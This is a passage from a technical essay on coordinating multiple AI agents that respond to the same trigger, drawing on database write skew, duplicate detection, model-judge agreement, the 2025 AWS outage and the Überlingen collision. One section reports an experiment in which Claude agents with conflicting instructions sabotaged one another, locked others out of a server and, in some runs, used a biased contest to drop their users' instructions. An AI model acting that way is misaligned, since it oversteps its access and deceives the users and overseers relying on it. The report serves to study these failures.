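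Clocks can reduce the uncertainty. If the two systems' clocks agree to within a minute and the stock stayed at 8 for an hour, a cancellation recorded in the middle of that hour must have happened while the stock was at 8. If the stock was at 8 for only 20 seconds, the recorded times may not show whether the two coincided. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* gives methods based on real-time clocks and adds a category stronger than "definitely", in which the condition definitely held in one specific joint state. "Definitely" doesn't require a single such state, since different possible histories can meet the condition at different points.

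#### Past or present

Both terms describe the past. By the time a monitor reports that the condition held, the stock may already be 30, and ordering another 100 would be pointless. Cooper and Marzullo therefore add a third term, *currently*. A monitor can establish it only if any process about to make the condition false first notifies the monitor and waits. At the manufacturer, the ledger couldn't record the 22 returned parts until the monitor had caught up. An ordinary program might do that in a moment, but an agent might need minutes, and warehouse staff would probably start working around the delay.

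Cooper and Marzullo developed the method for Meta, a toolkit whose rules have the form "when condition do action", much like the manufacturer's instruction. For a pressure vessel, they suggest connecting the sensor directly to the shutoff valve, so that the sensor closes the valve before reporting the pressure.

Which of these meanings a principal needs depends on what the trigger is for. To reorder parts, an agent mainly needs to know whether P is short now. "Possibly" may be enough for detecting faults because, as Cooper and Marzullo point out, a program that could have reached an erroneous state almost certainly has a bug, even if it didn't reach that state this time.

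### When two correct checks break a rule

Agents can also agree completely about the state and still break a rule that both of them checked. The standard example in the database literature is a hospital that must always have at least one doctor on call. Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, describe a program that checks whether at least two doctors are on call and, if so, takes one off. Alice and Bob are both on call, and both ask to leave at the same time:

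| Step | Request from Alice | Request from Bob | On call once both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds two doctors on call | | |
| 2 | | Finds two doctors on call | |
| 3 | Takes Alice off call | | |
| 4 | | Takes Bob off call | None |

If either request had finished before the other began, the later one would have found a single doctor on call and stopped.

Many databases allow this fault, known as write skew, under a setting called snapshot isolation. Each transaction reads from a fixed snapshot of the database, and two simultaneous transactions cannot both change the same record. But Alice's and Bob's requests change different records, so the database detects no conflict.

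Write skew differs from the uncertainty about part P. Three histories fit the records of the stock and the order for part P, whereas in write skew no sequence of the two requests fits what they read. Neither Alice's request nor Bob's read the other's change, so each would have had to come first. Databases prevent such results with a stricter setting, serializable isolation, which guarantees that the outcome matches that of running the transactions one at a time in some order.

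The manufacturer could run into write skew while trying to fix its double orders. Suppose the principal adds the instruction "if two orders for P are open, cancel yours". The purchasing and warehouse agents each see two open orders and cancel their own, so no parts arrive. The original double order has the same structure. Both agents read "no open order" and each added a new record, so neither overwrote the other's data.

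Fresh data doesn't prevent this. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes an Amazon database whose transactions start from an up-to-date snapshot, even across several regions. The database still allows write skew because it rejects a transaction only if another one has changed the same record. Its designers chose this rule because far fewer transactions fail under it, and they help customers design their tables so that transactions that would together break a business rule have to change the same record.

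Developers can do this only if they know which checks depend on each other. Ports and Grittner mention the Wisconsin court system, which had hundreds of tables and more than 20 programmers writing new queries. It wasn't feasible to work out which transactions could interfere and keep that analysis up to date. This analysis would probably be harder with agents, since a language model may generate different queries each time it carries out the same instruction.

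#### A case with language-model agents

*CoAgent* reports a similar failure from a live computing cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version. The other had to prepare a test copy of one of these services, using the same version as the original. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed. The other agent then read the faulty version and made its copy about a second and a half later. Two seconds after that, the repair agent fixed the original.

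Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive live traffic at the next release. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the correct version. They never changed the same service, so dividing the services between them would not have helped.

*CoAgent* concludes that a stronger model would have acted no differently, which may go too far. The repair agent's final check listed the new copy, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident. A more careful agent might have looked at the copy's version and caught the fault, though this was possible only because the copy appeared before that check.

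In ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, agents working at the same time without coordination reached a valid result in 13% of trials. These trials don't show how often ordinary tasks conflict.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The DynamoDB outage combined a stale view with a broken rule. The DNS Enactors were ordinary programs, not AI agents, but the manufacturer would recognise the arrangement, with several watchers waiting for the same event. AWS published the basic sequence, and Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team added details in a conference talk, of which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, posted an automatic transcript:

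1. A program called the DNS Planner kept producing new address plans. Three Enactors in separate data-centre zones all tried to apply the latest one. A single Enactor could do the work, and the others were there in case it failed.
2. Before updating an endpoint, an Enactor had to take that endpoint's lock. One Enactor lost the contest for a lock several times in a row. It waited after each attempt and fell far behind the other two.
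3. This Enactor had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached the main regional endpoint, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan there. The delayed Enactor replaced it with the old one.
4. The Enactor that had finished the newer plan was deleting plans many generations older. It deleted the plan that the endpoint had just started using, and the endpoint lost all its addresses.
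5. The next update should have repaired this. But every update also had to save the previous plan, in case engineers wanted to return to it, and that plan no longer existed. All the Enactors were stuck, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

The lock worked as designed, letting only one Enactor at a time change an endpoint, but it didn't ensure that the Enactor's plan was still current. The designers had accepted that an Enactor might install a slightly old plan, because the next update would replace it. Deleting very old plans was also safe, as long as none of them was in use. Together, the two actions broke the rule that the plan in use must exist. As with the doctors, each action changed a different record. One changed which plan the endpoint pointed to, and the other deleted the plan.

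The next update failed to restore the addresses because every update had to save the previous plan, in case engineers wanted to return to it, and that plan no longer existed. AWS reported that none of the Enactors could apply further plans and that engineers had to repair the records by hand.

Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) notes that every mechanism involved, including the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up and the saved plan, was there to make the system more reliable. Recovery was slower because the engineers' repair tools relied on a working Enactor and the one alarm that pointed to the cause was buried among hundreds of others.

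AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide because the same race could have happened in any region. According to Howard, the team had fixed the race and validated the fix by 22 October, and the automation was running again in every region by 28 October. AWS also promised further protections against applying incorrect plans.

To validate the fix, the team wrote a formal model, a mathematical description that lets software check every state the system can reach. Small code changes had introduced the race over the years, so a formal model of the original design would not have caught it. Similarly, a new sentence in a prompt or a new version of the AI model can change what an agent does between its check and its action, so a principal who has checked the design once would have to check it again after such changes.

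### What a shared dashboard leaves unsolved

A principal might try to end these disagreements by giving all agents one dashboard or shared memory. This helps most with partial views, because every agent can then see both storerooms. If the stock and the orders are in one database that applies changes one at a time, the database also shows which change came first. A dashboard that collects figures from two separate systems doesn't show this, because it combines readings from different moments. All the agents see the same figures, but those figures may describe a state that never existed.

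Agents that see the same state can still duplicate work, as the ones that all checked on the hour did. A dashboard could make duplicates more likely, because an agent that would otherwise have missed the shortage would see it too.

A shared memory also needs rules, and *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026) identifies two gaps in them: when and in what order one agent's entries become visible to the others, and what a reader should do with outdated or contradictory entries. The paper found no formal definition of consistency for such memories. The survey *Always-On Agents* (June 2026) credits *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* with the first formal ranking of consistency guarantees for such systems. The survey also warns that outdated or corrupted entries can spread between agents through the shared memory.

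Some shared stores guarantee only that all copies of the data will eventually agree. Yang and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because an agent can act on an invalid state before the copies agree. In one of their examples, an agent broadcasts a plan and another sends a correction, but a third agent has already started on the original plan. The third agent may finish that work before all the agents have the same messages.

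Agents may also make poor use of a shared store. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu and colleagues compared broadcasting messages with writing to shared files. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 40% of runs with broadcasts but only 32% with files, although the agents exchanged about as much information both ways.

An agent that has read a dashboard keeps the old figure in its context until something prompts it to read again, even if the dashboard is always up to date. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu and colleagues tested this with 40 questions about a set of files. They altered a fact in a file, let the agent read it, and immediately restored the correct text. All three models they tested answered all 40 questions correctly when the files never changed, but got between 15 and 24 right with the outdated text in context.

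A short alert that the file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31. Liu and colleagues examined one model's runs in detail and found that it often didn't reread the file after an alert, but was right in 17 of 18 cases when it did. The test is harsher than most real work, because every question depended on a fact that had just changed. It still shows that models will rely on an old reading even when they could get the correct one with a single tool call.

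Software can also replace the outdated text in the agent's context, and all three models answered every question correctly when it did. But this doesn't revise the summaries, plans and decisions that an agent has already based on the old text. If the assistant reads a stock of 12 and writes "P needs no order" in the shared memory, correcting the 12 doesn't change the note. The purchasing agent may then read the note, see that it is only an hour old, and not check the stock.

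## When two detections are the same occurrence

An agent has to recognise a repeat detection before it can skip it. If the warehouse agent finds P short at 10:00 and the purchasing agent finds it short at 10:30, they may have found the same shortage or two different ones. A claim doesn't settle this, because the agents still have to work out whether the shortage they have found is the one already claimed.

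Two detections belong to the same occurrence if one response is enough for both. Counting the responses needed usually gives the same number of occurrences as counting how often the condition comes true, but the counts can differ. If the stock falls below 10 twice in a morning and the manufacturer needs only one order, the two falls are one occurrence.

### Events and states

*Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of trigger. An event, such as "the doorbell rings", happens at an instant. A state, such as "it is raining", is true or false at any given time and can last. Events can be counted directly, but counting a state requires choosing which moments to count, usually those when it changes from false to true.

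In the manufacturer's instruction, "falls below 10" is an event and "no order is open" is a state. The warehouse agent gets a notification for every booking, so it can follow the instruction as written. The purchasing agent looks every half hour and never sees the stock fall, so in practice it checks whether the stock *is* below 10. The two agents therefore follow slightly different rules and will behave differently if someone cancels an order.

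People disagree about such rules too. Huang and Cakmak asked 60 people when they expected simple smart-home rules to start. For rules with a single event, 75.8% of answers put the start at the moment the event occurred. For rules with a single state, only 36.7% put it at the moment the state became true, and others put it at any time while the state lasted. For rules that combined an event with a state, 85% put it at the event, provided the state was true. For rules with two states, which is how the purchasing agent treats the instruction, no answer had a majority.

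In a second study, 42 people wrote rules themselves. One task was to write a rule that sends an email on days when they reached work by 9:00 am. Half of them wrote "if I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which requires both events to happen at the same instant, so it sends no email when they arrive early. Only nine wrote the version that works, "if I am currently at work and it turns 9:00 am".

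Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, tested whether people notice when a rule will misbehave. They identified ten classes of bug, related to control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. They assigned each of 153 online participants to one rule format (two events, two states, or an event with a state) and asked them to predict what a series of ready-made rules would do. The rules introduced events with "if" and states with "while", and half contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, the bug made it harder for participants to predict correctly what the rule would do. People who write an instruction may therefore not see that it will fire at the wrong time, even when the wording distinguishes events from states.

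Changing "if" to "when" probably isn't enough to mark that difference. In an earlier study described in Andrao's doctoral thesis on how non-programmers understand such rules, 20 people gave 371 descriptions of home automation and used the two words interchangeably. A principal could instead write "whenever stock is below 10 and no order is on its way", where both parts describe states.

These studies concerned home-automation rules, which software interprets the same way every time. But a language model interprets an instruction afresh each time it reads it, so two agents given identical wording may interpret it differently.

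### Three hard cases

The stock falls to 9, a return lifts it to 11, and it falls to 9 again. The manufacturer wants only one order, because its 100 parts cover both falls. The second fall requires a new order only if the first order is no longer going to arrive, for example because somebody cancelled it when the returned parts came in. An agent that counts falls would order twice in either case.

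**The order is cancelled while the stock is still 8.** The manufacturer normally wants a second order, although the stock hasn't changed, because the first won't arrive. Whether it needs the parts depends on why the order was cancelled. It still needs them if the supplier had run out, but not if a manager cancelled because the factory will stop using P. The instruction's condition is true in both cases. The warehouse agent gets no notification, since nobody has booked any parts in or out. The purchasing agent finds "stock 8, no open order" at its next check and orders again.

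If one agent reports "P is low" and another reports "the supplier failed to deliver P", they are probably describing one problem, since the stock is low because the delivery didn't come. If the supplier has abandoned the order, the manufacturer needs one replacement order. If the parts are merely late, it only needs to call the supplier. Two orders are right if the missing parts were meant for something else, such as a customer's job that needed all 100, because the stock would then have been low even if they had arrived. Whether the reports describe one problem or two therefore depends on what the missing delivery was for, which may not appear in either report.

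In each of these cases, the stock ledger doesn't show whether the two detections are the same occurrence. The agents have to look at the orders, and sometimes at the reasons for them.

### Older ways to recognise a repeat

In the simplest method, the source gives each event an identifier, and every copy of the notification carries it. This works well for redelivered messages, as with the activity identifiers in Teams. But identifiers only distinguish the things the source assigns them to. The ledger assigns them to bookings, and one shortage can involve several bookings.

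Alarm designers often use separate thresholds for setting and clearing an alarm, a technique called hysteresis. A thermostat might switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20. For part P, the alarm could be set when the stock falls below 10 and clear only when it reaches 15, so a brief rise to 11 would not clear it. If the gap is too wide, however, the alarm may stay set for months and combine separate shortages into one.

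A quiet period suppresses further detections for a fixed time after the first, like the three-hour cooldown in Microsoft's SRE Agent. The period should last about as long as the response takes to work. If P takes three weeks to arrive, a three-hour quiet period ends far too soon, but a three-week one could hide a second shortage that needs its own order.

Rule engines, which run collections of if-then rules, have a method called refraction that stops a rule from firing repeatedly while its condition stays true. It is named after the refractory period of a nerve cell, the pause after firing when the cell can't fire again. OPS5, a rule language from the late 1970s, gives each item of data a new number whenever the program adds or changes it. A match consists of a rule and the numbered items that satisfy it, and the rule can fire only once on each match.

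Refraction detects repeated data, which is not quite the same as a repeated occurrence. If the stock goes from 9 to 8, the new stock entry gets a new entry number, and a rule that tests only for "stock below 10" fires again on the same shortage. If someone cancels an order, the stock entry keeps its old number and that rule does not fire again. A rule that also tests for "no order open" can fire again after a cancellation, because its match disappears when an order appears and returns when the order is cancelled.

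The table compares these methods on the first two hard cases. The agent places an order after the first detection, and each method, used on its own, determines whether the agent places another.

| Method | Stock goes 9, 11, 9 | Order cancelled at stock 8 |
|---|---|---|
| *What the manufacturer normally wants* | *No second order* | *A replacement* |
| Identifier for each booking | Second order | No replacement |
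| Set below 10, clear at 15 | No second order | No replacement |
| Quiet period of three weeks | No second order | No replacement until it ends |
| Refraction, testing stock only | Second order | No replacement |
| Refraction, testing stock and open orders | No second order | A replacement |

Only the last method handles both cases correctly, because it accounts for whether a response is already under way. But it requires every order to reach the rule engine immediately, which the check-then-act gap prevents when several agents share the work. OPS5 also keeps all its data and its record of past firings in one program. The manufacturer's three agents have separate contexts, and none includes a record of which readings the other agents have already acted on.

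### Conditions without a sharp edge

A language model can also watch for conditions that ordinary software cannot test. Suppose the manufacturer tells its agents, "If a customer seems upset, ask a manager to call." No source issues an identifier when a customer becomes upset, and there is no number to compare with a threshold. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms from vague ones. A term is ambiguous if it has several meanings, as "upset" can mean angry or distressed. It is vague if people can't tell whether a particular case falls under it even when its meaning is fixed.

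Researchers often measure agreement on such judgements with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 models as judges, found that 85% agreement on one common benchmark corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

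The study closest to the example of the upset customer is *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), which used recorded calls between eye patients and an automated clinical agent. Three people listened to 150 patient turns and marked each as frustrated or not. Pairs of listeners reached kappas of 0.67 to 0.78, and all three agreed on 78.5% of turns, so even people who heard the full recording disagreed about roughly one turn in five. The words alone don't always show whether a patient is frustrated. Two patients both answered "Some of the time", and the listeners marked one as frustrated and the other not.

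Michael and colleagues then gave five models the transcripts of a larger set of calls. Among 39 one-word turns in which the patient was frustrated, each model flagged only three or four, always including the same three. The models agreed closely on these turns mostly because they all missed the frustration, so adding more watchers of this kind would do little to prevent a missed execution.

Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of the 39 when it was given the audio and told to attend to how the patient spoke. It flagged four when it was given the audio and the prompt used for both kinds of input. Two agents built on the same model can therefore disagree about the same call because their prompts differ.

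Models agree much better on clear cases. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sorted 572,645 model outputs into five defined categories, according to whether they contained explicit reasoning, and chose the same category for 97%. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models whether a fixed check could settle a condition or whether it needed judgement. Pairs of models reached kappas of 0.92 to 0.99 on obvious cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions from financial rules and the EU's AI Act. *S-Bus* reports a kappa of 0.46 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether an agent had used a piece of shared data, and attributes the disagreement to borderline cases.

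Extended reasoning doesn't seem to make models agree more. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models judged 100 moral scenarios. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, for several judges), was 0.78 without extended reasoning and 0.79 with it.

#### The most lenient agent decides

Much of the disagreement comes from the models' different thresholds for flagging a case. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) had two models judge whether advice had lost sight of the user's goal, in 1,610 cases. GPT-4.1 flagged 30.9% and Kimi-K2 20.4%. The paper's agreement statistics imply that both models flagged about 17% of cases, GPT-4.1 alone flagged 14%, and Kimi-K2 alone flagged 3%.

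If these were two agents that each acted on their own verdict, the principal would get two responses in 17% of cases and one response in another 17%. Requiring an agent to claim the occurrence before acting would prevent the double responses, but one of the agents would still act in 34% of cases, more often than either would alone. When several agents watch without voting, one "yes" triggers a response, so the most lenient agent effectively sets the threshold.

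A principal also can't easily pick a strict model and rely on it. In Rhodes's tests on regulatory text, GPT-4o classified 41 of 231 conditions as ones a fixed check could settle, while Llama classified 145 that way, including all but two of GPT-4o's 41. On 73 rules for an AI agent, GPT-4o classified 62 that way and Llama only 48. Rewording a condition can also change a model's answer. When Rhodes reworded borderline conditions without changing their meaning, Claude Opus reversed 33% of its labels and GPT-4o reversed 44%, compared with 5% and 7% for clear cases.

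Complete agreement becomes less likely as the number of agents grows. In *Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models* (2026), six models made 190 judgements about the roles of characters in stories. Pairs of models agreed on 82% of them on average, but all six agreed on only 59.5%.

Repeated checks, like extra agents, raise the chance of a false alarm. If an agent wrongly judges a calm customer to be upset with probability r at each check, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k checks is 1 − (1 − r)^k. With r at 2% and 50 checks, that is 64%. The true figure is probably lower, because the model reads much of the same conversation each time and so its errors are probably correlated. But an agent that checks after every message may still switch between "upset" and "calm" even if the customer's mood never changed. If each switch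 to "upset" counted as a new occurrence, the manager would call the customer several times.

### Recognising two reports as one incident

There seem to be few measurements of how accurately language models recognise that two reports describe the same incident. A related experiment shows how much their descriptions can vary. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find the main themes in 1,000 pieces of customer feedback. They asked three questions, such as "what are the top customer pain points?", and repeated each ten times on identical data. To compare two runs, they used a measure called theme churn:

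churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two runs, and M is the number that match in meaning. When the model grouped the feedback afresh each time, average churn was 0.765. At that rate, two lists of five themes would share little more than one theme. Two agents with the instruction "if a new complaint appears in the feedback, open a ticket" might well open differently named tickets for the same complaint.

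Churn fell to 0.104 when the agent used a stored list of themes with each piece of feedback already assigned to them, and the number of comments for each matching theme didn't vary at all. A stored list in effect supplies the identifier that a vague condition lacks. The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, so an agent with a stored list may repeat the same mistake every time.

Without such a list, software usually compares the reports themselves. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes how researchers removed duplicates from 895 reports of AI misbehaviour on social media. They grouped reports with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and type of action within 60 days if their texts were similar enough. They then checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. They warn that the method can miss duplicates and merge separate incidents.

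Both errors would be likely at the manufacturer. "P is low" and "the supplier failed to deliver P" describe different things in different words, so a similarity test might well treat them as separate occurrences even when they have one cause. Two real shortages a month apart might produce identical reports, which the test would merge. A stricter test makes fewer wrong merges but leaves more duplicates.

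Even experts can find it hard to say which reports belong together. *GPTrace* (2025), a tool that groups software crashes by their cause, used a benchmark in which each label was supposed to stand for a separate bug. Earlier researchers had found that some labels shared a root cause, and the work on *GPTrace* found another redundant label.

#### Merging or splitting

Treating one occurrence as two causes a duplicate response, while treating two occurrences as one leaves one of them unhandled. As with an unfinished claim, the right choice depends on how likely each error is and how much harm it does. An agent in doubt should usually treat the detections as separate for a safety alert, but for a payment it should usually treat them as one and ask someone.

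A wrong split is also easier to find afterwards, because the manufacturer has two orders to compare. A wrong merge leaves one order and one closed report, and nothing looks out of place until the part runs out. An agent that merges reports should therefore attach the second report to the open case instead of discarding it. If the person who handles the missing delivery of P also sees the low-stock report, they can work out that the delivery was for a customer's job and place the second order.

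## Conflicting responses to the same trigger

The manufacturer's agents can agree that they have all found the same shortage of part P and still respond differently. The purchasing agent orders 100 units from the supplier. The warehouse agent moves 100 units from the company's second warehouse. The assistant has read in the engineers' email that a new design will replace P, so it marks the part as discontinued. The instruction mentions only ordering, but an agent with wide permissions may find what looks like a better way to handle a shortage.

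### A test for conflict

To find out whether two responses conflict, a principal can ask two things about them:

1. Do they lead to the same result in either order?
2. Is the result of doing both at least as acceptable as the result of doing only one?

| Pair of responses | Same result in either order? | Acceptable together? | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 100 units; mark P discontinued | Yes | Yes, the factory uses up its old stock | Harmless |
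| Order 100 units; move 100 units | Yes, 208 units | No, unless the factory needs that many | Wasteful |
| Order 100 units; mark P discontinued | No | No | Contradictory |

In the last pair, the result depends on which action happens first. If the order goes out first, the manufacturer receives 100 units of a part it is about to stop using. If the assistant marks the part first, the order system may reject the order.

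The order of additions usually doesn't matter, because 8 + 100 + 100 is 208 whichever delivery comes first. Order does matter when two agents set the same field to different values, because the later value replaces the earlier one. Some shared data types avoid the problem by allowing only operations that give the same result in any order, but *CoAgent* points out that most business logic doesn't work that way.

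Software can often answer the first question by itself, but the second depends on what the principal wants. If a large job needs 200 units of P, ordering 100 and moving 100 is right.

Two identical orders also fail the second question, so a duplicate is a special case of a wasteful pair. A receiver can recognise a duplicate by comparing it with the original, but this doesn't work for conflicting responses. The purchase order goes to the supplier, the transfer to the warehouse system and the new status to the parts list, so each receives a single request and has nothing to compare it with.

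A claim on the shortage itself would work better, since it covers whichever response its holder chooses. It hardly matters which agent gets the claim when all of them would place the same order, but here the fastest one would decide whether the manufacturer buys the part, moves it or drops it.

### Termination and confluence

Database designers faced a similar problem when they added rules that react to changes in the data. In the early 1990s, Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein used Starburst, an experimental IBM database, to develop a way to analyse such rules before they run. A Starburst rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and an action to carry out. The action can change the data and trigger further rules.

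**Termination** means that the rules eventually stop triggering one another. To check it, the analyst draws a point for each rule and an arrow from one rule to another if the first rule's action can trigger the second. If no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, the rules must terminate.

Suppose both of the manufacturer's warehouses have the rule "if stock of P falls below 10, move 100 from the other warehouse". The first has 8 units and the second has 105. The first rule moves 100 units, which leaves 108 and 5. The second rule then moves 100 units back, which restores 8 and 105 and triggers the first rule again. Both rules work as written, but the transfers repeat indefinitely. In the diagram, the two rules point at each other.

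A loop in the diagram shows only that the rules might keep triggering each other forever. If the second warehouse held 500 units, the rules would stop after one transfer. As part of the analysis, a person therefore inspects each loop and confirms that something ends it.

A set of rules has **confluence** if the final state is the same whichever ready rule fires first. If the rules terminate, checking them in pairs is enough. A pair may fail if one rule can trigger the other, switch it off, or change data that the other reads or writes. The check must also include any rules that one of the pair can trigger and that would run before the other. If a pair fails, the programmer can show that the overlap is harmless or give one rule priority, which fixes the order.

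Checking for confluence answers only the first question in the test for conflict. If the manufacturer's agents order and transfer parts independently, the manufacturer ends up with 208 units whichever agent acts first, which is confluent but wasteful. If the agents act one at a time and recheck the condition first, the first response removes the condition and the second agent does nothing. The manufacturer then gets either an order or a transfer, depending on which agent went first. This isn't confluent, but the principal might be happy with either outcome.

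The original analysis compared rules only by which data they touched, so it could flag pairs that never interfere in practice. Later methods also considered what the conditions and actions meant. Even the original analysis is hard to apply to language-model agents, because nobody has a list of the actions an agent might choose. The principal can only assume that an agent may do anything its tools allow. If all three agents can change stock, orders and part statuses, nearly every response can affect every other. Removing tools that an agent doesn't need makes the analysis more useful. For instance, a warehouse agent that cannot place orders cannot order a part that the assistant has just discontinued.

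Harmful interactions between home automation rules appear easy to create. In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019), Wang, Datta and colleagues simulated plausible households using the installation counts of 315,393 published rules on IFTTT, a service that connects devices and apps. In 66% of these households, the rules could interact in ways that created a vulnerability. This figure includes loops and rules that interfere with each other's conditions, as well as directly conflicting actions. Because the households were simulated, it doesn't show how often these interactions occur in real homes.

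### Responses that feed each other

*CoAgent* gives an example of two agents that can keep each other busy forever. Two numbers, x and y, both start at 16. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. If the x agent goes first, x becomes 8 and then y becomes 4. If the y agent goes first, y becomes 8 and then x becomes 4. Either result is acceptable.

If the agents act at the same moment, both read 16 and write 8, a result they would not produce by acting one after the other, in either order. Notifying each agent when the other changes a number it has read, so that it can correct its work, does not solve the problem, because each correction makes the other agent's last answer out of date. Once x is 8, the y agent sets y to 4. The x agent then sets x to 2, so the y agent sets y to 1, and so on.

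A fixed order between the agents stops this. If the x agent ranks first, it uses the original y of 16 and sets x to 8, whatever the y agent does. The y agent then receives a notice of the change, sets y to 4 and stops. If the y agent had already set y to 8, that one notice would be enough for it to correct the value.

| Arrangement | Final x | Final y |
|---|---|---|
| Both act at once, no notices | 8 | 8 |
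| Notices in both directions | None, keeps halving | None, keeps halving |
| Notices from the x agent to the y agent only | 8 | 4 |

The fixed order works for the same reason that a rule diagram without loops does. The x agent's change affects the y agent, but no effect comes back to the x agent. *CoAgent* bases its coordination method on such an order.

The ranking is arbitrary here because the principal has no preference between the two results. But when one agent orders a part and another discontinues it, the ranking determines the result for the manufacturer, so the principal should choose the ranking deliberately.

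### Three agents with incompatible instructions

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with agents that had no ranking and didn't at first know about each other. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on one software project, and each had to translate its server program from Python into a different target language. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for four hours each time, and based the design on behaviour it had seen in real use.

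The instructions created a loop. Whenever one agent deployed its version, the other two found that the program was no longer in the language they had been told to use, so they had a reason to replace it again.

All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the other agents' work and protect their own, sometimes by disguising their programs or shutting the others out of the server. But the evidence fitted a more ordinary explanation equally well, that a colleague had a different instruction. A replaced program looks much the same in both cases to an agent that sees only its own context.

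Anthropic counted a run as a truce only if all three agents agreed to a resolution. Runs could also end by force, when one agent locked the others out, or by passivity, when all but one gave up. Some never settled. The models differed greatly:

- Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs.
- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reached one in fewer than half, since most of their runs ended by force or never settled.
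- Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, though not always peacefully at first. In some Mythos runs, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done.

In many of the successful runs, the agents realised they had conflicting instructions. They left each other apologies, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers what the others are trying to do, and partly on whether it is willing to stop and ask. General capability alone didn't ensure this, and more capable models could also take forceful action faster.

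A truce between agents doesn't necessarily give their users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest between programming languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The contest settled which agent would continue, but no user had agreed to choose the language that way.

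The experiment was designed to be difficult, with three goals that could not all be met and enough access for the agents to lock one another out. The manufacturer's agents would usually have compatible goals and narrower permissions. But if the assistant keeps marking P as discontinued and the purchasing agent keeps changing the status back so it can order P, they are in the same kind of loop. Telling each agent that colleagues may be working on the same records would probably make it less likely to interpret their changes as hostile, but it wouldn't settle whether the manufacturer should keep P.

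### Priority rules and the Überlingen collision

A priority rule settles a conflict by stating in advance whose response counts. Aviation has long used such rules because aircraft have two separate protections against collision. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart using radar, and most airliners also carry a warning system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their systems coordinate and issue instructions called resolution advisories, one for a crew to climb and one for the other to descend.

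On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger plane were both flying at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, reconstructs what followed:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
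| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's pilot starts the descent. In the same second, TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller, who doesn't know about the advisories, tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:32 | The planes collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

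The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Simulations also showed that the first TCAS advisories would have kept the planes safely apart if both crews had followed them. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

#### The rule before and after

A priority rule existed in 2002, but not every document contained it. ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, pointed out in a letter after the accident that it had already told pilots, in its 1997 training guidance, to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. ICAO's operating procedures, however, left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's flight manual described following the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional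 aid, yet the crew's rules also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. A copilot with no official duties on the flight twice pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The first time, the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The danger was known before Überlingen. In January 2001, two airliners over Japan came within about 10 metres of each other, the aviation news service FlightGlobal reported. Both were descending, one because its pilot followed an advisory to descend, and the other because its pilot continued a descent the controller had cleared, despite an advisory to climb. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and avoided a collision with violent last-moment manoeuvres. The investigation report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen.

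ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). Under the new text, in ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003), pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory, and they must tell the controller as soon as they can.

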